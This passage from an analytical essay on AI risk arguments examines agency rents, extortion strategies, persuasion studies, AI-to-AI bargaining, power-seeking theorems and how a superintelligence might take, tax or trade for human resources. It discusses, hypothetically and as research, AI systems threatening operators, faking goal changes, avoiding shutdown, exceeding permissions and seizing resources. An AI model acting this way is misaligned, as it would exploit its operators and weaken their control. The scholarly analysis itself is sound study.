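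The economist Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, applies the model to persuasive AI but expects that in most cases nobody could define all the possible states of the world. This seems to be the model's main weakness as a guide to real operators. "Safe" and "unsafe" are easy to list, but a manager reading a forty-page proposal can't list everything the system might have left out, so she can't calculate what its silence implies. The 60% limit is therefore reassuring only for decisions simple enough for her to work out how much weight to give a favourable report.

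### Hidden information and agency rents

Operators also lose out to a better-informed system when they delegate work to it. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the principal (here, the operator) can't fully observe what the agent (the system) knows or does.

Suppose the managers want a weekly stock forecast. The purchasing system needs 60 hours of computing time to produce one in an easy week and 100 in a hard one. The two kinds of week are equally common, and only the system can tell them apart. A forecast is worth as much to the managers as 150 hours of computing. If they allot 100 hours, they get a forecast every week, for a net gain of 50 hours a week. If they allot 60, they get one only in easy weeks, for an average gain of 0.5 × 90 = 45. So they allot 100, and in easy weeks the system has 40 hours left over for its own purposes.

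Those 40 hours are an agency rent, the amount an agent gains beyond what the job requires because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. The managers made the best choice available and still gave up those hours. They could reduce the rent by metering the system's computing or having a rival system bid for the work.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have definitions for much of what AI researchers call scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals. Whether economists' findings also apply to AI is more controversial.

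### The dispute between Hanson and his critics

Christiano described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence by pursuing goals that are easy to measure, until people can no longer recover when many automated systems fail together. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the large literature on principals and agents does not support this fear. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when more information is hidden, results are noisier, agents are harder to replace, or agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. They usually model agents as perfect reasoners, and the rents those agents earn still tend to be modest.

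Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, which would leave people better off overall. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers to help run the kingdom, and doubts the child would do worse by choosing more capable ones.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually high rents. He didn't think so, because AI systems could collect ordinary rents and do most of the harm later, using what they had accumulated. Economists' models estimate how much an agent can extract but not what it will do with the proceeds. If an agent buys a gun with her earnings and shoots her employer, the employer's enormous loss isn't an agency rent.

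Carlier and Davidson also doubt that the existing models fit AI. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and note that results often change when the assumptions do. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they leave out the accidents that worry many AI researchers. Carlier and Davidson mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is told to reduce the acidity of the oceans and uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

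Hanson replied in the comments that people can object to any theory's assumptions. He pointed out that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so models that include unawareness should also help explain ordinary agency problems, unless unawareness about AI is very different in kind or scale. He thought it was up to those who believe this to produce such models. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why hidden information should produce rents at all if agents compete for the work. Carlier and Davidson then weakened their claim, saying that AI agents "could" get some rents rather than that they "will".

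Hanson's position seems reasonable on the narrow question of rents. The factors he lists could push an AI's rents either way. A system that anyone can copy is easy to replace, which should lower its rents, but copies of one model may coordinate more easily than strangers do. His example of the young monarch is less reassuring. An able regent might govern better than a dull one every year and also be better at keeping the monarch from ever taking over. The kingdom could prosper while its ruler lost control of it, so modest rents don't show that loss of control is unlikely.

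The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals stopping AI systems from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson reply that if people couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems, people would soon notice and stop using the systems. That seems optimistic, because in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had exceeded their permissions, but kept deploying such agents. As far as the companies' accounts show, none of the incidents depended on incoherence in the agents or the people running them.

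### Extortion in repeated games

An agent can also exploit a coherent opponent without hiding anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

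Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that guarantee one player an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. In one of these, the extortioner looks only at the previous round. She cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only her opponent did, and 0 if neither did. Over a long game, whatever her opponent does, the average scores obey this rule:

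her score − 1 = 3 × (his score − 1)

If he always defects, both players soon get 1 point a round. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, so he averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 points and she averages 3.73. So if he cares only about his own score and takes her strategy as fixed, his best response is to cooperate every time, even though she takes most of the gains. Remembering more of the game wouldn't help him.

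If he thinks she might change her strategy, he might do better by defecting until she offers a fairer split. Press and Dyson point out that the game then becomes an ultimatum, which he can reject, lowering both their scores. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", his refusal only lowers his own score. Much the same would be true if he were playing against a program that nobody was supervising.

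Extortioners do badly against each other, because neither ever starts to cooperate. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) concludes that the advantage of recognising and exploiting other players doesn't last in an evolving population, since opponents evolve to counteract it.

People also resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each without telling them that their opponent was a computer. The two extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but they averaged 19.2 and 20.8 euro cents a round, against 23.5 and 23.7 for programs with generous strategies, which let the other player come out ahead. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with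 generous ones, even though cooperating more would have earned them more money in both cases.

Someone who cares about fairness as well as money can refuse an unfair deal without being inconsistent, and her refusal makes extortion less profitable. This protection doesn't come from coherence, and it may be weaker against machines. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when games were longer and people knew they were playing a computer. Because both conditions had changed, it is hard to say how much of extortion's advantage was due to people being less offended by a program.

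Whether one person can successfully extort another seems to depend on the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried extortion but succeeded only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

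### Threats, promises and altered goals

Committing to a strategy in advance is valuable in bargaining more generally. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one would find any share below $80 unbearable, and the other knows this, the other will probably accept $20. Accepting is the coherent choice for someone who cares only about money, because $20 is better than nothing.

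An AI system that didn't start out with such a preference might give itself one. Normally a system has a reason to protect its goals, since a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. A paperclip maximiser that started to want thumbtacks would make fewer paperclips. But if the new goal makes other agents behave differently, the change may pay off by the standards of the old one. Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which this is likely:

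- The AI expects the change to produce better results by its current goals.
- It cares how other agents treat it.
- Those agents can observe its goals, at least in part.

The change can make both promises and threats believable. Suppose the purchasing system threatens to stop ordering stock if the managers cap its spending. If stopping would also hurt the system, the managers can dismiss the threat, unless they can see that the system now minds breaking its word more than it minds the damage. A good reputation might serve the same purpose, but Miller and colleagues think it would count for less with an AI, because a system that had cheated someone could visibly rewrite its goals and ask everyone to trust the new version.

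The tactic has several weaknesses. Two agents who both insist on $80 will get nothing. Others also have good reason to doubt that the AI has changed its goals, because it would prefer to fake the change or hide a mechanism that later restored the old ones. And a system far more powerful than everyone around it wouldn't need to bargain. The tactic also requires that others can observe the AI's goals, which looks especially hard for a language model because its goals are not written down anywhere in its code. It might have to commit by more ordinary means, such as a contract with a penalty for backing down.

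Operators can make commitments too. The wholesaler could bar managers from granting the system new powers in response to a threat, and require a board vote to change that rule. A manager who has no authority to give way is harder to pressure. The rule is hard to write because, as Miller and colleagues admit, it isn't easy to distinguish blackmail from a shop refusing to hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

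### How persuasive AI systems are

The theory shows that an AI could influence coherent operators, but not how well present systems can persuade anyone. The strongest evidence that they can persuade better than people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and received larger bonuses the more they changed people's minds.

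| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply on average and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that its advantage came from supplying more information, faster, rather than from exploiting a weakness in people's reasoning. It also suggests an easy precaution for operators, who could require a system to argue for its proposals in short messages with time to think between them.

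*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive, but these methods also made what the models wrote less accurate. A coherent listener who can't check the facts may therefore receive more information and still end up further from the truth.

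People in such studies have agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

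The secret campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbots were capable enough, since one of the models was Claude Sonnet 5, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had found its model family more persuasive than rivals. But the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the secret campaign never saw it mentioned. People who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

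Participants in the secret campaign were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The attempt to persuade was far more obvious in the open conversation, yet that conversation had by far the larger effect, so noticing that a chatbot is trying to persuade you may not protect you much.

An operator's position is more like the open conversation than the secret campaign. If managers ask the purchasing system whether they should cap its spending, they have raised the subject and will probably read a long answer. They also have more at stake than someone answering a survey, and can ask an accountant to check the figures. None of these experiments tested people making decisions about an AI system they were responsible for, so the size of the effect on operators is unknown. There is some evidence that AI can influence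 actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes models that tried to get people to sign real petitions without revealing that aim. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

Some recent experiments in which AI systems negotiate with each other show how much a more capable bargainer gains when both sides use the same channel at the same speed. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) had models bargain when neither side knew the other's limit. When selling, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its own cost,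 while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 still reached agreement in 95.6% of its negotiations as a seller, more than any other model.

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic interviewed 69 employees about which of their belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy, gave each a $100 budget, and had Claude models do all the haggling. It ran four versions of the market at once, but employees actually exchanged goods based on only one. In two versions, including the real one, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

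On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the user's instructions.

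The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were colleagues trading small items for an experiment, and they might have examined the deals more closely for a large purchase such as a house.

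The losing side in these results need not be incoherent, and the bicycle's owner may have had consistent preferences. The $38 sale was only simulated, but if it had been real, having the weaker agent would have cost the owner $27, and a check for money pumps would not have revealed a problem. Anthropic could measure the difference only because it had run the same market several times with different agents. The wholesaler's managers would see only one set of prices, which might look fair to them even if the purchasing system kept part of each discount for itself.

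## Whether an unexploitable AI would compete with people for resources

An AI system that could outbargain its operators would do so only if it wanted something they had. Premise A4 of Argument A is that, for most goals a coherent AI might have, it would do best by taking resources that people hold. Coherence alone doesn't imply this, because the axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together but not what they are about.

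### What the AI's goals would have to be like

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk. The wholesaler's purchasing system could likewise be coherent and have the sole goal of following its managers' latest instruction. If they told it to hand back its budget, doing so would best serve that goal.

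*Instrumental Convergence*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, compares AI systems to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel sometimes. The comparison works best for long journeys, since someone driving to the corner shop can get there without refuelling.

A4 therefore follows from A3 only with several further assumptions. The AI's goal must concern the state of the world, not just the AI's own conduct, and additional resources must keep helping it achieve that goal. The AI must also care less about people keeping their resources than about what it could do with them, and be able to take them without losing more than it would gain.

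Suppose the purchasing system wants 500 crates to arrive by Friday, values success at 1 and failure at 0, and is 99% confident that its own budget will be enough. Taking money from other people could then raise its expected value by at most 0.01. If taking the money carried a 2% risk that the managers would switch the system off before the order went through, it should leave the money alone. But if taking the money had no downside, it should take it. A modest goal therefore shrinks the incentive to take resources but doesn't remove it. A system that wanted as many crates as possible, for ever, would have far more to gain.

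### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a simple model of an agent that does have such goals. The world consists of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent values only the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total.

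A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields more, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to the region, a cheap lunch there can't lower its total utility. If the extra resources also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could change its total utility.

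Their illustration, the Bit Universe, can be worked through with two regions, each a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible. Suppose the AI's row is 0000 and the people's row is 1010, which is how they like it. The AI starts with no energy. Each 1 in its own row is worth 1 to it, and each 1 in the people's row is worth w.

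If the AI used only its own row, it could burn two cells and turn the other two into 1s. But when w is 0, it does better to burn all four of the people's cells and fill its own row with 1s, which doubles its utility from 2 to 4. The best plan changes as w rises:

| Value of w | AI's row at the end | People's row at the end | AI's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 111X | 1X1X | 3 + 2w |
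| Above 1 | 1XXX | 1111 | 1 + 4w |

If the AI left the people's row alone, it would get 2 + 2w, which is never the most it can get. Even when it cares a great deal about their row, it turns the row into what it values instead of what they value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the same in reality because human preferences are complicated and an AI's are unlikely to match them.

If people defended their cells so well that burning one took more than the single unit of energy it yields, an AI with w = 0 would leave their row alone and settle for a utility of 2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that taking resources on Earth would require that much energy relative to the gain, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million more in plants and other living matter. Space contains far more energy, but that wouldn't protect people,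 because the AI could take both. They accept that an AI would trade with people if it gained more that way than by force.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) finds the result about indifferent agents unsurprising, comparing it to his own lack of concern for the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. He also points out that somebody has to set the weights in the Bit Universe, and that designers would naturally give the people's region a high one. The table shows why a high weight may not be enough, since the AI would also have to value the right things about the region. Thorstad also suggests cruder safeguards, such as having the AI ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic. An AI that refused to touch the people's row without permission would end up with 2 + 2w, and it could still be coherent if it counted breaking the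 rule as a large enough loss. The theorems don't address whether training could reliably produce such an AI.

### Counting reward functions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what an agent would do if it cared little about a region, but not how many possible goals would lead it to take resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to count goals. In their models, an agent moves between states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows whichever policy collects the most reward.

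In a slightly simplified version of their main example, an AI can shut down, enter a left-hand room or enter a right-hand room, and it can never go back. Shutdown is a single permanent state. The left room has one state where the AI can stay permanently, and the right room has two. Suppose the AI cares only about its long-run average reward, and these four permanent states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, shutdown has the highest reward in six, the left room in six and the right room in twelve. The AI should therefore avoid shutdown in three quarters of the cases.

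The theorems define "most" in the same way. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and list every function that results from shuffling its rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every starting function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the share that favours avoiding shutdown in the original example from at least half to at least three quarters. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, which has far more states, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

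The theorems require a symmetry between the options. The right room contains a copy of the left room, meaning we could relabel the states so that anything the AI can do on the left, it can also do on the right. If a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that favours going right. This pairs every reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right, so at least as many favour going right. The planning horizon also matters. An AI that cared only about its next reward would be equally likely to prefer either room, because each has one entrance.

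The "power" in the paper's title is a measure of how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, if each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A permanent state in the right room has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

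Power in this sense is about the agent's own options, and an agent can gain it without leaving anyone else worse off. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower others. Their theorems support the claim that many goals favour staying switched on, but fall well short of establishing A4.

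### Whether counting predicts behaviour

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tests the method by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI might do something like count sheep. The AI can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland had 97 permanent states and the two rooms had three, the best state would be in Dreamland in 97% of shuffles. So either we could make most AIs harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated AI would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being off, in which case counting states doesn't predict what it will do.

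This objection seems strong. A defender could reply that the rooms stand for a real world full of things an AI might care about, whereas Dreamland is empty. That is plausible, but it assumes something about the AI's goals, and the counting was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

The counting also gives every shuffle equal weight, however unlikely it is in practice. Thorstad imagines valuing four ways of treating an old lady: helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In three quarters of the ways to shuffle these numbers, a crime gets the highest value, the same share that favoured avoiding shutdown. This doesn't make him 75% likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and an AI's training won't either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function,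 but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the AI to seek power in harmful ways.

Thorstad adds that an agent can find something useful without doing whatever it takes to get it. He could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For A4 to be true, an AI would have to want people's resources more than everything it would give up by taking them.

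### Random goals

Gallow treats an AI's desires as random. He supposes that we know nothing about them, so our estimate of how much the AI values an outcome is the same for every outcome, and learning how much it values one outcome doesn't change our estimates for the others. An outcome includes what the AI did to bring it about, so the AI might like or dislike the act of taking resources. If its only two options are taking people's resources and leaving them alone, these assumptions make it equally likely to prefer either one.

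With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. The AI tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of his examples with three acts, it picks the most predictable 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%. It also tends to keep its options open. Suppose it sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If its values for the prizes all come from the same distribution, it has a 10% chance of liking the first prize best, so it waits 90% of the time. Finally, like the paperclip maximiser, it tends to preserve its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes this last bias, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

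Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. An AI that likes having further choices might even play Russian roulette if surviving a round let it choose again and the safe option ended the game.

The bias towards keeping options open can still favour taking resources when they give an AI more options. Suppose an AI can choose between two projects if it leaves people's money alone, or among ten if it takes the money. If each of these 12 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it takes the money is ten in 12, or about 83%. Gallow accepts that this can happen in particular decisions, but denies that it is the rule. For example, getting rid of people might leave an AI with fewer choices, since other agents keep presenting it with new decisions.

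The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a position in between in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often can't tell which option offers more of it without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a port gives more power than a laboratory to someone who wants to ship grain, but less to someone who wants to make medicines. Near-absolute power would be useful to both. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more predictive for an AI with a good chance of gaining such power. If he is right, A4 depends partly on A5, because an AI that could take almost everything is also the kind most likely to find that useful.

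*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. It tries to avoid Gallow's objection by deriving this from premises about the AI's persistence instead of from a distribution over goals. But it still has to be shown that AI systems will satisfy those premises, and the milk-delivery system may not if it has no use for the time after the delivery.

The formal results rest on quite different assumptions:

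| | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Turner and colleagues | Gallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over goals | None; the agent cares little about some region | Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally | Random, with no outcome favoured in advance |
| Planning horizon | As many steps as the plan needs; only the final state counts | Unlimited, for the main result about shutdown | One choice or a series |
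| Available actions | Moving resources between regions | Moving between states | Whatever the decision offers |
| Cost of taking | Taking must pay for itself | Not modelled | Part of the outcome, and as likely to please the AI as not |

None of these results supports A4 as a claim about most goals. They better support a narrower claim, that an AI will tend to take people's resources if it has open-ended goals about the world, gives little weight to what people want to keep, and can take things easily. Whether AI systems will meet these conditions depends on how developers train them, and little on whether the systems are coherent.

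### What trained models do

Some simple systems have gathered resources that their tasks did not call for. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys, which also learned to collect keys as an end in itself. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible and caused deforestation when researchers moved it elsewhere.

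These cases lend A4 only limited support. The key collector still gathered keys though it had stopped opening chests, so training had apparently made collecting keys a goal in itself. This suggests that a system could compete for resources without any of the reasoning in A4, but Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as training covers a wider range of situations.

As evidence that language models understand more, he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said it would not, on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan described to it, but not what it would do if it found a less obvious shortcut while working towards a goal. The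 AI agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026 are more relevant because they were acting, not just answering a question. If they took the extra access because it helped with their tasks, they fit A4 better than the key collector does.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give a purchasing system an order that its own budget covers, leave another department's account unlocked, and vary how useful the extra money would be and how likely the system was to be caught. A system that valued money for its own sake would take it even when the order was certain to succeed without it. A system that reasoned as A4 describes would take more when its budget was tight and less when the managers were watching.

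## Whether the stronger agent takes, trades or outgrows the weaker

Premise A5 of Argument A is that an AI system that wants resources people hold will be able to take them whether or not its operators object. But the AI might instead grow richer through ordinary trades until people own very little, or it might gain more by buying from people or taxing them than by robbing them. There are models of all these outcomes, and the weaker party does much better in some than in others.

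### Outgrowing people by betting better

A man and a woman bet against each other on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. She knows this, but he thinks the coin is fair. In each round, they both stake all their money, dividing it between heads and tails according to their credences, so she puts 60% on heads and he puts 50%. They then share the pot in proportion to what each staked on the winning side.

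If she starts with $1 and he starts with $99, she has about $1.20 after one head or 80 cents after one tail. In general, a head multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. It is easier to work with the logarithm of this ratio, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

average change per round = 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

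The logarithm starts at ln(1/99), or about −4.6, and reaches 0 when the two are equally rich. At 0.020 a round, that takes about 230 rounds, in which she goes from 1% of the money to half of it. In about a third of such games, though, luck would leave her share below 5% or above 95% by then. If they play long enough, she is almost certain to end up with nearly everything.

The game is a simple case of a model described in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), in which wealth moves between investors in the same way that probability moves between hypotheses when someone learns by conditionalisation. The man's credences are coherent, so nobody could make a Dutch book against him, but he loses because his credences are inaccurate.

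Weaker agents can also lose their wealth to stronger ones across a whole economy. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately become the richest and drive the others out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that the result holds generally when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event. For example, an investor might be certain that a coin will land heads half the time in the long run, when it will actually do so 60% of the time. He thinks that future is impossible, so he sells whatever he would own in it for almost nothing, and he is left with almost nothing when it happens.

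### How the less accurate survive

The man could have kept his $99 by refusing to play. Blume and Easley describe work by Condie (2008) on investors who dislike unknown odds, like the people who preferred the urn with known contents. If the economy's total wealth is steady, these investors can hold safe assets, avoid trading and survive alongside people who know the true odds. If total wealth is uncertain, somebody has to bear that risk and is paid for it, so investors who stay out gradually fall behind.

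People also have wealth that they cannot bet. In *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity*, Cao (2018) found that investors with wrong beliefs always survive if they cannot pledge their future non-financial wealth, such as wages. They may lose their savings, but they still receive later wages.

Saving can outweigh accuracy. In Blume and Easley's model, an investor's chances depend on a survival index:

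survival index = ln β − I

Here β measures patience, the value the investor places on consumption next period relative to this one. I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth, and for the man it is still 0.020. Anyone with a lower index than somebody else eventually loses almost everything. In the coin game, β is also the share of their wealth that players keep in the game each round, spending the rest. If the woman keeps 95% and the man 98%, he gains ln(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031, a round from saving more. This exceeds the 0.020 he loses from being wrong, so he will end up with the money.

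Markets are incomplete when people cannot bet on some events. Blume and Easley give an example in which two people save by buying the same asset. One correctly expects it to double their money, and the other expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and the realist has no way to bet against him. They start equally rich, but ten periods later the realist has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

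Markets do not always reward coherence either. A bettor who wanted only to maximise her expected dollars would satisfy all four axioms, but she would stake everything on heads whenever the odds were favourable. With a 60% chance of heads, her chance of having any money left after ten rounds would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) note that rational investors can lose out to people who follow rules no rational investor would use.

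Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found that the process is "excessively slow" with realistic figures, even when everyone has the same preferences. The coin game shows why. If the man's error were half as large, so that he believed the chance of heads was 0.55, the woman would need about 900 rounds instead of 230.

An AI system could outgrow people in this way if it could own wealth, predicted better than they did, reinvested nearly everything it earned, and found enough people willing to bet against it. Most people bet little, live on wages, and keep their savings in a house or a pension fund, which protects them from better forecasters as long as they can earn wages. That protection would weaken if AI could do most jobs more cheaply than people. Even then, a smaller share of wealth need not make people poorer. Total wealth stays within fixed bounds in most of these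 models, but AI might make the economy grow quickly. People could also still be able to switch off the machines even if they owned only a small share of the economy.

### Robbing, taxing or trading

An AI that could overpower people would not have to outgrow them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what such a system would do if it cared nothing for human welfare. In his example, a superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He starts with a government strong enough to punish theft, then removes people's protections one at a time.

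If a government is able and willing to punish theft, the superintelligence buys its zinc at the market price. But if recovering stolen zinc would cost more than people lost in the theft, they would let the theft go, and the superintelligence would know this.

Now suppose that no government can punish the superintelligence, but people can move their mines to the territory of a rival that takes less. Taking everything is worth 100 to the superintelligence this year but only 20 in each later year, because so many people leave. Skimming is worth 60 every year, since people stay. (The numbers are only for illustration.) Let δ be how much it values income next year relative to income this year. The two policies are then worth:

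skimming: 60/(1 − δ)

taking everything: 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ)

Skimming is at least as good as taking everything whenever the discount factor δ is 0.5 or more. At 0.9, skimming is worth 600 and taking everything is worth 280. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

Even if there is no rival and people are trapped, a ruler who takes everything this year will find less to take next year, because people who expect to lose their zinc have little reason to mine it. The same calculation applies, with taxation in place of skimming. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a settled autocrat has a stake in how much his subjects produce.

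In the last case the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in future output. People can respond by mining only what they need to survive, because nobody can steal zinc that is still in the ground. To get more, the superintelligence has to pay in advance. If buying zinc is worth 50 to it and leaving people alone is worth 40, it will pay as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 80% as much as zinc delivered now.

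| What protects people | If the superintelligence is patient | If it is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| A government that can punish theft | People sell their zinc at the market price | The same |
| Rivals to whom they can flee | They lose a little every year | They lose everything once, then a moderate amount every year |
| Its stake in their future output | They lose a little every year | They lose everything, year after year |
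| Their ability to stop producing | They sell their zinc for payment in advance | It ignores them and they live at subsistence |

Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse with each case. The table supports this for the first three cases, most clearly when the superintelligence is impatient, but not for the last, where people facing a patient superintelligence receive the same payoff as under an effective government. There is better support for Thompson's other conclusion, that the worst outcome occurs only when the ruler is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

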